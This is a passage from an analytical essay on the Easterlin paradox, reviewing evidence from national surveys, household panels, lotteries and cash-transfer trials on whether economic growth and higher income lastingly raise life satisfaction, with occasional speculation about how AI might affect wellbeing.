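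The test also cannot detect a change that all countries share. If happiness fell by the same amount each year in every country, the difference in trends between fast-growing and slow-growing countries would not change. To detect harm from AI that occurred at the same rate everywhere, researchers would have to look at the average trend itself.

### Leaving out the former communist countries

The result depends partly on which countries Easterlin and O'Connor include. When they add 13 former communist countries to the 54 in the values surveys, the effect of an extra point of growth rises from 0.001 to 0.005, which is significant only at the 10% level. When they add 27 such countries to the 96 in the Gallup data, it rises from 0.002 to 0.006, which is significant at the 5% level.

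They leave these 13 countries out because the happiness surveys there began too late to show a long-run trend. Output fell steeply after communism collapsed, and people lost guaranteed jobs, healthcare and education. The surveys began near the bottom of this slump or after it, so a line that starts there measures a recovery. Ten other countries, including Russia and Hungary, stay in because their surveys cover most or all of the slump.

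They also checked whether growth explained the recovery. If it did, happiness should have risen fastest in those of the 13 countries whose economies grew fastest, but it did not. Happiness rose quickly in the group as a whole, and growth rates do not explain why. This supports their decision, although 13 countries are too few for a strong test.

Sacks and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the argument by analysing former communist countries separately from the rest. Between the first and last surveys, the gradient was 0.69 in the ten former communist countries and 0.35 in the others, where it was significant at the 5% level. They called the argument "quite simply, wrong". Their result shows that the former communist countries were not solely responsible for the relationship in those data. But the surveys were only about eleven years apart, so they cannot establish that the relationship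 would last for 28 years.

The exclusion is harder to justify in the Gallup data, which begin in 2005. Easterlin and O'Connor leave out the 27 countries they class as moving from socialism to capitalism, on the grounds that the data miss the collapse of the 1990s. But one of those countries is China, whose economy grew rapidly throughout that decade. The exclusion also removes many of the fastest-growing economies, which are especially useful for testing whether growth raises happiness.

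The Gallup result also depends on the minimum length of the series. When Easterlin and O'Connor accept series of ten years instead of twelve, the effect of growth rises to 0.005 and becomes significant at the 10% level, even without the former communist countries. They attribute this to short-run ups and downs. But the change adds only eight countries, including Yemen, where income and happiness both fell steeply, and Côte d'Ivoire, where both rose quickly, so the cause could be a few unusual countries rather than the length of the series.

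Leaving out the 13 countries in the values surveys is therefore reasonable. Those surveys provide the best evidence for the paradox, while the Gallup data support it less clearly.

### Poor, middle-income and rich countries

An average across all countries could also hide differences between poor and rich ones. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, looked for such differences in 1.5 million people's answers to Gallup's ladder question, collected in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Within a country, people with twice the household income of otherwise similar people rated their lives about 0.3 points higher. The gap was similar in poor and rich countries. These comparisons are between different people at one time, so they don't estimate the effect of economic growth.

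Oparina and colleagues studied growth in 106 countries with at least ten annual surveys each. They compared each country with itself over time and removed changes that all countries shared in a given year. They then added controls for the make-up of the population, such as age, education and unemployment, and for five social conditions: social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. The table converts their results into ladder points per doubling of GDP per head.

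| Country group | Without controls | With all controls | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Lower-middle income | 1.3 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Upper-middle income | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| High income | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |

In poor and middle-income countries, satisfaction rose with GDP. Oparina and colleagues found no significant relationship in rich countries, but this doesn't show that growth has no effect there. Without controls, the estimate for rich countries is larger than the one for poor countries, but too imprecise to be significant. With all the controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 points per doubling, so growth could be substantially beneficial or harmful, as they acknowledge.

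The choice of controls also affects the estimated benefit of growth. If growth makes people healthier and health makes them more satisfied, holding health constant removes part of that benefit from the estimate. But if good government causes both growth and satisfaction, failing to control for it overstates the benefit. Oparina and colleagues cannot tell from the Gallup data which of these is happening.

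O'Connor objects that comparing a country with itself from year to year mostly captures short-run fluctuations, whereas the paradox concerns long-run trends. The choice of years makes the problem worse, since 2009 to 2019 was largely a period of recovery from the financial crisis. Oparina and colleagues control for unemployment to reduce the influence of the business cycle, but they accept that eleven years is short. They also warn that their upper-middle-income group includes eight of the 13 countries that Easterlin and O'Connor exclude, which may inflate that group's result.

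The objection is sound, but it does not settle the matter for poor countries. Easterlin and O'Connor found no relationship in less developed countries using Gallup series that were only a few years longer. Both sides lack the decades of data from poor countries that the question requires. Some rich countries do have long series. Oparina, Clark and Layard point out in Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?* that average happiness has not risen in line with substantial growth in the United States, Germany and Australia.

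### National rises and falls that last

Results for individual countries depend a good deal on the choice of survey and period. The table gives the average yearly change in happiness and in GDP per head for four large countries, using data from Easterlin and O'Connor.

| Country | Values surveys: happiness, points a year | GDP growth | Gallup ladder: happiness, points a year | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
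| China | +0.004 (1990–2018) | 6.2% | +0.050 (2006–2019) | 6.0% |
| India | −0.006 (1990–2012) | 6.1% | −0.109 (2006–2018) | 6.9% |
| Nigeria | −0.035 (1990–2018) | 6.0% | +0.011 (2006–2019) | 1.5% |
| Russia | +0.005 (1981–2017) | 1.3% | +0.055 (2006–2018) | 3.3% |

China's trend is almost flat over 28 years because large changes in reported satisfaction cancelled out. Satisfaction fell in the 1990s, when unemployment rose and the social safety net broke down, and recovered after the government changed its policies. Russia's flat trend also combines a collapse and a recovery, and its starting point comes from a single region, Tambov.

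The long series for India and Nigeria have a different weakness. Deaton warns that the early rounds of the World Values Survey in India, China, Ghana and Nigeria sampled mostly literate people in cities, who were almost certainly more satisfied than the average citizen. If later rounds reached more of the poor, satisfaction would seem to stagnate or fall even if nobody's life had got worse. In Gallup's surveys, India's average ladder score fell by about 1.3 points in twelve years while GDP per head more than doubled. This kind of sampling change cannot explain that fall, because Gallup used national samples from the start.

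Lasting changes like this are evidence against complete adaptation. If people adapted fully and quickly to everything, average satisfaction would stay close to flat over the long run in every country. On Gallup's ladder, Bulgaria gained about 1.6 points between 2007 and 2019, and Venezuela lost about 2.2 points between 2005 and 2017, as its economy shrank. In the previous section's invented example, a steady loss stopped lowering satisfaction after a few years. If a fall continues for twelve years, either people were not adapting fully or their circumstances were getting worse at an increasing pace. The second is plausible in Venezuela.

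Large economic losses do not always show up so clearly in wellbeing data. Kuwait's GDP per head roughly halved between 2006 and 2019, but its average ladder score fell by only about 0.4 points. GDP is a poor guide to household income in an oil-exporting country, so many Kuwaitis may not have lost much income. Recessions, by contrast, seem to lower satisfaction more than booms raise it (see the later section on setbacks).

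A smaller loss could go unnoticed even if nobody adapted to it. Suppose everyone's income fell by 2% a year for ten years, which would leave them about 18% poorer. If halving income lowers satisfaction by 0.3 to 0.6 points, the average would fall by only 0.1 to 0.2 points over the decade. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people per country each year, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of 0.2 points between two surveys of that size. A researcher would need larger samples, or many surveys over many years, to distinguish this decline from no change.

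### Harms that cancel out the benefits of growth

A flat trend can also mean that growth raised satisfaction while something else, such as weakening social ties, lowered it. Some researchers have therefore studied when growth goes with rising satisfaction. O'Connor cites Małgorzata Mikucka and colleagues, who found that this is more likely where income inequality is stable or falling and social capital is stable or improving. Shigehiro Oishi and Selin Kesebir found that growth does not improve happiness when inequality rises.

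Adaptation alone can't easily explain these findings. If people simply got used to higher incomes, growth should raise satisfaction as little in countries with strong social ties as in countries where those ties are weakening. But comparison with others could explain part of the pattern, because rising inequality leaves more people below the incomes they compare themselves with.

Unemployment and weak social protection are the other main candidate explanations. They fit China's decline in the 1990s and some European evidence. Oparina and colleagues recount that Easterlin and O'Connor studied ten European countries over 35 years and found that changes in happiness were correlated with changes in the generosity of the welfare state but not with changes in GDP.

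Japan is a less certain example. Easterlin and O'Connor cite a study that found happiness began to improve in the 1990s and 2000s, even though growth had slowed, and credited a wider safety net. Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction in the government's survey fell between 1992 and 2007, and they blamed unemployment. Economic security matters in both accounts, but they differ on whether the Japanese were becoming happier.

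All of this evidence is correlational. Satisfied people may trust one another more, and a government that expands welfare may also improve people's lives in other ways. Even so, Sarracino, Burger and colleagues, in *When economic growth improves subjective well-being*, argue that governments should try to create the conditions in which growth makes lives better, since growth alone does not guarantee this. According to Oparina and colleagues, the study compared the first and last Gallup surveys in each country and found no overall correlation between growth and happiness, although the two rose together in a substantial share of countries.

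Some harms may add to growth. O'Connor describes a theory of "defensive growth", in which people lose something they used to have for free, then work and spend more to replace it. Recent studies give the theory some support, finding that inequality, distrust and pollution are linked to higher consumption. If AI weakened friendships and people paid for companionship instead, GDP would rise because of the harm. Satisfaction might then stay flat because the purchases made up for the loss, and an economist who saw only national averages for income and satisfaction could mistake this for people getting used to being richer.

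## Household surveys: rising aspirations and comparison with others

National averages cannot show whether satisfaction stays flat because people get used to higher incomes or because they compare themselves with others who are also getting richer. Household surveys can help separate the two because they record how much income people say they need, how their satisfaction changes in the years after a raise, and how much the people around them earn. But incomes in these surveys are not randomly assigned, as they are in the lotteries and experiments in the next section, so each result has more than one possible explanation.

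### How much income people say they need

The Leyden school, a group of economists in the Netherlands around Bernard van Praag, began measuring aspirations in the early 1970s. They asked people what monthly household income they would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good or very good in their own circumstances. Clark and colleagues report that in about twenty European countries, when a household's income rises by $1, the amounts it names rise by about 60 cents within roughly two years. If people's standards were fixed, those amounts would not change after a raise. Van Praag called this shift in standards "preference drift". Economists first estimated its size by comparing different households at one time, and later found the same figure when they followed households over time.

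If aspirations rise by 60 cents for each extra dollar of income, they offset much of the gain but not all of it. Differences between countries also suggest that people's standards adjust only partly to their incomes. In the 1990s about 3% of West Germans had less than the income they considered the minimum, compared with up to 90% of Russians in 1993. If Russians' standards had fallen as far as their incomes, far fewer would have been below their own minimum. But their economy had only just collapsed, so they had had little time to adjust.

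The Leyden economists assumed that each step between labels, such as from "sufficient" to "good", stands for an equal step in welfare. Prati and Senik describe an experiment that supports this. When asked which ages they would call young, middle-aged or old, people divided the expected human lifespan into equal intervals of about 15 years. However, if people fit labels to the range they know, the labels will shift when that range changes. Prati and Senik point out that preference drift could therefore reflect rescaling as well as higher aspirations.

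Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, tested whether people with higher aspirations are less satisfied. Between 1992 and 1994, about 4,500 residents of Switzerland rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10 and named an income that would be "sufficient" for their household. Among people with the same income and similar circumstances, those whose sufficient income was twice as high were 0.27 points less satisfied. Among people with the same aspirations, those with twice the income were 0.30 points more satisfied. The two effects are opposite and nearly equal in size, and Stutzer could not reject the hypothesis that only the gap between aspirations and income matters.

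A higher income still helps, because aspirations rise by less than income does. In Stutzer's data, 10% more income went with 4.2% higher aspirations. At that rate, doubling a household's income raises its aspirations by about a third, which cancels 0.11 of the 0.30-point gain. The remaining 0.19 is the effect of income that Stutzer found when aspirations were left out of the calculation.

Residents' aspirations were also 1.9% higher where the average income in their community was 10% higher. Higher living costs could explain some of this. But the figure was 2.3% for people who had contact with their neighbours and 1.2% for people who did not, although both groups faced the same local prices. The difference is probably due to people comparing themselves with their neighbours, unless sociable people differ in some other way that affects their aspirations.

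The average "sufficient" income in Stutzer's study was 4,422 francs a month, well below the average actual income of 5,653, so the question captures something closer to a minimum than an ambition. Unhappiness could also raise aspirations, if unhappy people believe that more money would make them happier. When Stutzer excluded the 137 least satisfied people, the effect of aspirations shrank by about two fifths. Stutzer then used community income to predict each person's aspirations, so that their mood could not influence the result. This gave a precise estimate only by assuming that nothing but the gap between income and aspirations matters, which is part of what the study set out to test.

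Stutzer found that aspirations had fallen less among people who said they had once been better off than they had risen among people who said they had once been worse off. This result comes from one round of interviews and relies on respondents' memories, but it agrees with the British study that Clark and colleagues cite.

### Following people after their income changes

In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people every year, so they can see whether the effect of a raise lasts. Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, used panel data on 7,812 West Germans up to 2000. They related each person's life satisfaction, rated from 0 to 10, to household income in the same year and in each of the four years before. They compared each person only with themselves at other times, so lasting traits such as a cheerful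 temperament could not explain any link between income and satisfaction.

Di Tella and colleagues estimate that doubling a household's income raises satisfaction by 0.16 points in the first year, but that only 0.06 points remain after four years. About 65% of the effect has faded by then, and the rest is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This does not establish that people adapt completely, because the standard error is large enough that anything from none to about four fifths of the initial effect could remain. When they looked back three years instead of four, which let them include more people, more than half of the effect remained and it was clearly different from zero. It is therefore fairly certain that some of the effect fades, but much less certain how much.

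Four years may also be too short for adaptation to show. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income Beyond Basic Needs*, Di Tella and MacCulloch found adaptation to income among wealthy Germans and in the richer half of European countries, but estimated that adaptation in those countries may take more than five years.

The German panel also records people's occupations, which Di Tella and colleagues used to measure status. They gave each job a prestige score based on how people in about sixty countries rank occupations. People became more satisfied when they moved to a more prestigious job, even if their income stayed the same. This effect did not fade over four years and, if anything, grew.

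This contrast would explain the Easterlin paradox well. People with prestigious jobs tend to earn more, so richer people would be happier at any one time partly because of their status, whose effect lasts. Growth cannot raise everyone's rank, so it would bring only the income effect, which fades. But the evidence on status is thin. In 81% of year-to-year comparisons a person's status did not change, and Di Tella and colleagues could reject equal adaptation to income and status only at the 7% level. They also calculate that over five years a typical difference in status matters as much as nearly three times a typical difference in income, but this ratio is so high mainly because the income effect they divide by is close to zero and imprecise.

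These estimates suggest that someone would be less satisfied for years if AI moved them into less prestigious work at the same pay. The German data cannot show how people would react if AI reduced the standing of everyone's work together, because nobody's rank would change.

Adaptation also varied between groups. Women, employees and supporters of left-wing parties adapted to income, while men, the self-employed and supporters of right-wing parties showed little sign of adapting. Only the difference between left and right was statistically clear, but it suggests that people do not all adapt at the same rate.

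Comparing people with themselves over time does not rule out reverse causation, because someone who becomes depressed may work less and then earn less. To check, Di Tella and colleagues looked at people who lost their jobs. Satisfaction fell from 7.0 to 6.5 among those whose workplace closed and from 7.2 to 6.6 among those whose employer dismissed them. Workers' moods could not have caused the closures, so the similar drops suggest that job loss lowers satisfaction rather than the reverse. But they provide little evidence about why the effect of a raise fades, and rescaling could also produce that fading.

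Di Tella and colleagues then asked whether adaptation could explain flat national trends in satisfaction. American GDP per head grew 2.8-fold between 1946 and 1998. By their estimates, this would have raised satisfaction by 0.21 points without adaptation and by 0.08 with it. For Japan's fivefold growth, the figures are 0.32 and 0.03, although the second would have been 0.13 if they had used the same long-run estimate as for the United States. Adaptation therefore explains only part of the flat trends in these calculations. Even without adaptation, the predicted gains are small for such large increases in income, because income has a small first-year effect in this panel.

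### Richer neighbours

To study how comparison with others affects happiness, researchers look for people with similar incomes who live or work among richer or poorer people. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched a survey of about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94, to average earnings in areas of about 150,000 inhabitants. In the simplest comparison, a percentage rise in a household's own income raised happiness exactly as much as the same percentage rise in average local income lowered it. On that estimate, a 10% rise in everyone's income in an area would not make anyone there happier.

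However, surveys measure household income with error, which makes its effect on happiness look smaller than it is. To correct for this, Luttmer also predicted each couple's income from their occupations and industries. The estimated effect of a household's own income then roughly tripled and became larger than the effect of neighbours' earnings. This suggests that people would be somewhat happier if everyone's income rose together, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

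Happy people might be more willing to settle in poorer areas, which could explain why people with poorer neighbours are happier. Luttmer compared the same people across the two rounds of interviews and found an effect of similar size, but it was significant only at the 10% level. Among people who had not moved, the estimate was too imprecise to be informative. Higher local prices were a less likely explanation. When Luttmer replaced people's own income with measures that local prices do not affect, the harm from richer neighbours became smaller but remained significant.

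Luttmer also considered rescaling, the possibility that people in rich areas feel as happy as anyone else but rate their happiness by a stricter standard. This should affect answers about specific events and worries less. Couples with higher-earning neighbours worried more often about paying their bills and argued more often about money, but their average score on a depression scale was no higher. Comparison therefore seems to cause real discontent about money, though perhaps not deeper distress. Neighbours' earnings also had a stronger effect on happiness among people who often socialised with their neighbours, but not among those who often saw friends from elsewhere.

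Other studies find that relative income matters at least as much. Clark and colleagues cite Canadian research that again found equal and opposite effects of own and local income. They also describe a survey of 9,200 Chinese households by John Knight and Lina Song, who asked people whom they compared themselves with instead of assuming a comparison group. Nearly 70% named their own village. With actual income held constant, people who thought their income was much above the village average were one point happier, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people who thought theirs was much below. But unhappiness may also lead people to judge their relative income to be lower.

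Few surveys ask this question, and the choice of comparison group can reverse the result. Using American Gallup data, *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) found that wellbeing tends to be higher where close neighbours are richer, but lower where people across the wider region are richer. According to the paper, other people's income can affect wellbeing through public services, living costs, expectations about one's own future income, and direct feelings such as envy or altruism. A rich neighbourhood may have better schools and safer streets, which could more than make up for any envy. Luttmer's areas are larger than most neighbourhoods, which may be why the negative effects outweighed the benefits in that study.

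People may also compare themselves with strangers. *Income aspirations, television and happiness* used the World Values Survey and found that income had a smaller effect on satisfaction among heavy television viewers than among occasional ones. It interprets this as evidence that television raises material aspirations, although heavy viewers may differ in other ways.

### When others' gains are good news

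Another person's success can also be encouraging. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this effect to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, drivers who are still stuck feel better, because they expect their turn to come soon. If it never comes, they become angry.

*When information dominates comparison* (Senik 2004) used panel data on 4,685 Russians from 1994 to 2000, when the economy was highly unstable. It found that people were more satisfied when their reference group earned more, which suggests that they saw others' incomes as a sign of their own prospects. *Ambition and jealousy* (Senik 2007) compared many countries, using the income of people in the same profession. Higher incomes among these peers lowered wellbeing in "old" Europe, where income mobility is lower, but raised it in the former communist countries of Europe and in the United States.

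The American result seems to contradict Luttmer's. Both could be right, because a pay rise for others in the same profession may be a better sign of one's own prospects than a pay rise for the neighbours. But Luttmer found signs that people suffer most from the success of neighbours with the same level of education, whose earnings should also help predict one's own.

Senik's positive results may have a less interesting explanation. Clark and colleagues warn that coworkers' income can pick up errors in how people report their own, and that the typical income of similar people may reflect what a person can expect to earn. If someone understates their income, the average for their profession may be a better guide to what they actually have. Higher average income in a profession would then go with higher satisfaction even if nobody thought about what their peers earned.

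If the tunnel effect is real, reported satisfaction could hold steady for a while in an AI boom that enriched only a few people, because others would expect to benefit later. Stable survey answers would then partly reflect hope, and satisfaction could fall once people concluded that they would not benefit, even if their own incomes had not changed.

### How much of the benefit of growth is left

The table compares how much of income's effect on satisfaction remains after people adapt or others' incomes rise too. The Stutzer figure combines the estimates above for a household whose income rises at the same rate as the rest of its community's.

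| Source | Place | What reduces the effect | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leyden school | About twenty European countries | Aspirations follow own income | About 40% |
| Stutzer | Switzerland | Aspirations follow own and local income | About 45% |
| Di Tella and colleagues | West Germany | Fading over four years | About 35%, very uncertain |
| Luttmer | United States | Neighbours' earnings | None in the simplest comparison, some with better income data |
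| Clark and colleagues | Several studies combined | Comparison, then adaptation | About 13% |

Clark and colleagues reach the lowest positive figure by multiplying two estimates. They use Knight and Song's estimate that about two thirds of income's effect is relative, so it disappears when everyone gets richer. They then assume that 60% of the remaining third fades through adaptation, as in the Leyden results, which leaves about 13% of the original effect. This calculation combines results from Chinese villages and European households, and treats comparison and adaptation as separate. The two may overlap, since Stutzer found that neighbours' incomes affect satisfaction partly by raising aspirations. If they do, the calculation counts some of the same loss twice.

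Oparina, Clark and Layard estimate that people with twice the income of others score about 0.3 points higher on the 0 to 10 scale. If between 13% and 45% of that gap remains when everyone gets richer, each doubling of national income would add between 0.04 and 0.14 points. If the true gap is closer to 0.7 points, as Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers believe, the gain would be between 0.1 and 0.3 points.

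The household evidence therefore suggests that adaptation and comparison cancel most of the benefit of growth, but probably not all of it. The range of remaining gains is consistent with Easterlin and O'Connor's long-run national trends, which were too imprecise to distinguish such gains from zero. It is well below the difference between rich and poor countries, which is 0.6 points per doubling of income. Rescaling could narrow that gap if some of what looks like adaptation or comparison is only people grading their lives more strictly.

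The same calculation predicts a fall of only 0.04 to 0.3 points if everyone's income halved. But this assumes that people lower their aspirations as readily as they raise them, which Stutzer's Swiss respondents did not do.

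## Experiments and lotteries: how long gains last

Lottery winners differ from losers only by luck, while people who earn more may differ from others in many ways. If winners are more satisfied years later, the prize is the likely cause. The same reasoning applies when researchers hand out cash or houses at random. It applies less strictly when a rule change suddenly reveals what other people earn. Findings differ on how long gains last. Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied over a decade later, while low-income Americans who received a monthly payment were more satisfied for only about a year.

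### Swedish lottery winners

In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) studied 3,362 players of three Swedish lotteries who answered a survey 5 to 22 years after the draw. In one lottery, they compared each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. In the other two, they compared winners of different-sized prizes. The survey invitation did not mention lotteries, so it did not prompt winners to think about their prize.

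Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Most winners spent the money slowly, and $100,000 spread over 20 years provides only about $6,000 a year. On that basis, the estimate implies that doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.5 points. That is close to the difference between richer and poorer people in the same sample, so the usual link between income and satisfaction is probably not just a result of satisfied people earning more.

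The effect showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000. Only the effect on satisfaction with their finances shrank over time. But the survey did not cover the first five years after a win, when people may adapt fastest, so the initial effect could have been larger. Early and late winners may also differ in other ways, because the timing of wins was not random.

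The prizes' estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large as the estimated effect on life satisfaction, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. If welfare consists of how people feel rather than how they judge their lives, the winners may have gained little.

Most earlier lottery studies were too small to settle the question. Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that one Swedish study of mental health had a 6.5% chance of detecting a plausible effect. A study with so little power finds a statistically significant result mainly when chance has inflated its estimate. In this case, a significant estimate would exaggerate the effect by a factor of nearly seven on average. Philip Brickman's famous 1978 study had only 22 winners and found no significant difference in happiness, but its estimate per $100,000 is almost the same as the one in Lindqvist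 and colleagues' new Swedish study.

### New houses in Latin American slums

TECHO, a Latin American charity, builds basic houses for families in the poorest informal settlements. Each 18-square-metre house has a sound roof and a raised floor, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. The charity could not build for everyone, so it chose families by lottery. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) studied 2,373 households in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. TECHO offered a house to 57% of them.

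TECHO built the houses in two phases. In each country, researchers interviewed families from both phases at the same time, when first-phase families had had their houses for about 24 months and second-phase families for about 16. After 16 months, the share of people satisfied with their quality of life was about 20 percentage points higher among families offered a house than among those not offered one. After 24 months, the difference was about 8 points, or 60% less. The gains in satisfaction with floors, walls, roofs and protection from rain were also 41 to 55% smaller after 24 months than after 16.

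Some psychologists had expected people not to adapt to improvements in basic needs such as shelter. These results suggest that they do, though not completely. Nobody measured the same families at both 16 and 24 months. The lottery determined who got a house but not which settlements came first, so the estimate of fading depends on the two groups of settlements being otherwise alike, and they looked similar before the building began. Cheap houses may also deteriorate, so people may have become less satisfied because their housing got worse rather than because they had adapted to it.

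The 60% figure is not a reliable measure of how fast people generally adapt. If a gain shrank by 60% every eight months, a gain of 20 percentage points after 16 months would have been 50 points after eight months and 125 points at the start. That is impossible, because a share of people cannot rise by more than 100 points. Either the gain faded more slowly at first or the estimate is too high.

### Monthly payments in the United States and Germany

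The largest American trial of a guaranteed income gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that the $1,000 group was more satisfied with life in the first year and had a better balance of positive and negative feelings. The effects were smaller and no longer significant by the second year, and slightly negative but still not significant by the end.

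Mental health followed the same pattern. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found large reductions in stress and psychological distress in the first year and none after that. Using an average over the trial that gave later years more weight, they could rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations.

Adaptation is only one possible explanation. One of the researchers suggests in an online post, *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, that recipients may have been disappointed that the money did not change their lives more, or may have faced unexpected costs after moving home or buying a car. The first year also coincided with the worst of the pandemic, when extra cash may have mattered more.

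The payments also came to matter less because other incomes changed. They were worth about 40% of the average household's income before the trial. During the trial, the comparison group's household income averaged about $48,000, up from about $30,000. Recipients' households earned about $4,300 a year less than the comparison group, partly because they worked less, so their total income, including the payments, was only about 15% higher. By the Swedish estimate, a difference of that size would raise life satisfaction by about 0.05 standard deviations, which would be easy to miss.

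Miller and colleagues also found that recipients could afford food more reliably in the first year but not by the end. If recipients had only become used to a better life, they should still have been eating better than the comparison group. So at least part of their material advantage seems to have disappeared, unless they had also become stricter about what counted as enough food.

A German trial had a very different result. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency*, followed 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years and 1,580 who did not. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone at the start and had modest incomes. During the payments, recipients' general life satisfaction was 0.35 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, and this gap showed little sign of fading. The gap in satisfaction with income did shrink, from 0.68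 standard deviations after six months to 0.35 after three years.

The German payments were larger relative to income than those in the United States, where recipients' households averaged three people. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that full control over the money helped the Germans change their lives. They saved about a third of it, slept longer and spent more time with friends. Germany's health insurance and welfare system may also have helped.

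Disappointment in the comparison group, who knew they had missed out, could have made the payments look more effective, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap. That group's general life satisfaction fell by only 0.08 standard deviations, while recipients' rose by 0.28. The size of the effect remains uncertain because there were only 107 recipients.

Eighteen months after the German payments stopped, recipients' combined score for mental health and wellbeing was still 0.36 standard deviations higher than that of people who had never received them, almost the same gap as during the trial. This was the trial's most surprising result, because if recipients' aspirations had risen with their income, losing €1,200 a month should have left them less satisfied than people who had never had it. They were no longer significantly more satisfied with their income, but they were not less satisfied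 either. They had known when the payments would end and had savings to fall back on, so an unexpected loss could have a different effect.

### Cash transfers in poorer countries

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined studies from low- and middle-income countries. After two years on average, recipients' subjective wellbeing was 0.13 standard deviations higher and their mental health 0.07 higher. Larger transfers had larger effects. Romero and colleagues (2021) found an average effect on psychological wellbeing of 0.115 standard deviations in these countries and 0.067 in rich ones, although different kinds of programme explain part of that gap.

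These gains can last for years. *Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) studied 3,365 very poor households in Malawi and found that, after 17 months, carers in those that received cash were more satisfied with their lives. A Zambian trial described in *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income* found that women who received child grants had higher wellbeing at both 36 and 48 months.

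How quickly the gains fade is less certain. According to *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers*, McGuire and colleagues found that the effects declined after payments ended. But people who have spent the money are poorer than they were while receiving it, so that decline does not measure adaptation. In an earlier version of their review, McGuire and colleagues (2021) called for more research on effects after five years or longer.

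| Study | People | What they received | When researchers measured satisfaction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist and colleagues | 3,362 Swedish lottery players | Prizes of different sizes, or none | 5 to 22 years after the draw | +0.037 SD per $100,000, no fading |
| Galiani and colleagues | 2,373 households in Latin American slums | Offer of a basic house | About 16 and 24 months after building | +20 percentage points, then +8 |
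| Vivalt and colleagues | 3,000 low-income Americans | $1,000 or $50 a month | During three years of payments | Positive in year 1, not significant later |
| Bohmann and colleagues | 1,687 Germans living alone | €1,200 a month, or nothing | During three years of payments and up to 18 months after | +0.35 SD during payments, most of it still present at the end |
| Kilburn and colleagues | 3,365 very poor households in Malawi | Regular cash, or nothing yet | 17 months after the first survey | Positive |

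SD stands for standard deviations.

### Learning what other people earn

Lottery winners gain money and also move ahead of other people. Pay disclosure studies isolate the effect of comparison, because people learn what others earn while their own income stays the same.

A newspaper put the salaries of California state employees online. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the website, then surveyed staff a few days later. Among people paid less than the median for their department and type of job, those who had received the email were less satisfied with their pay and job and more likely to be looking for a new job. The email made no clear difference to people paid more than the median. The study measured job satisfaction only days after the email, so it cannot show whether the disappointment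 lasted or affected people's satisfaction with life.

Norway provides evidence over a longer period. Its tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the change widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29% and the life satisfaction gap by 21%. The change applied to the whole country at once, so other events around 2001 could have contributed. Average satisfaction could also have risen or fallen while the gap widened.

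### When the neighbours receive cash

Experiments in Kenya have produced conflicting evidence on whether one household's gain harms its neighbours. In *Your Gain Is My Pain*, Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro (2015) studied a programme that gave cash to randomly chosen poor households. They found that people became less satisfied with life when their neighbours grew richer, and that this fall was larger than the benefit of receiving a transfer. It was largest among people who received nothing themselves.

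*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied a much larger programme, which gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages. It found no such harm to the wellbeing of households that received nothing. Those households also spent more, because recipients bought goods and services from local people. Prices barely rose. These economic benefits may have made up for any envy.

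The wider evidence gives little reason to expect serious harm, on average, to people who receive nothing. In their 2021 version, McGuire and colleagues report that two studies found negative effects on this group, but that the average effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

### A lottery for the right to migrate

New Zealand uses a ballot to choose among Tongans who apply to move there. *Miserable Migrants?* (Stillman, Gibson and colleagues, 2015) compared winners who migrated with applicants who lost. Migration almost tripled people's incomes and improved their mental health, but they became less happy. Looking back, migrants judged their welfare to be higher than before the move, but the ratings they gave before and after it showed no improvement.

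Either rising aspirations or rescaling could produce this pattern. Comparison with others could too, since many migrants went from relatively well off in Tonga to relatively poor in New Zealand. They also left relatives and a familiar culture behind, so a real loss may have offset the gain in income. The ballot shows that a large rise in income need not raise reported happiness, but it cannot separate these explanations.

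### Gains that reach everyone

Most of these experiments cannot show what would happen if everyone gained at once, because they compare people who gained with people who did not. A lottery win raises both absolute and relative income, so the Swedish estimate of 0.5 points for a doubling of income combines the two effects. Doubling everyone's income would add the full 0.5 points if relative income does not matter, but only about 0.17 if two thirds of the effect of income is relative, as Clark and colleagues assumed from the Chinese village survey.

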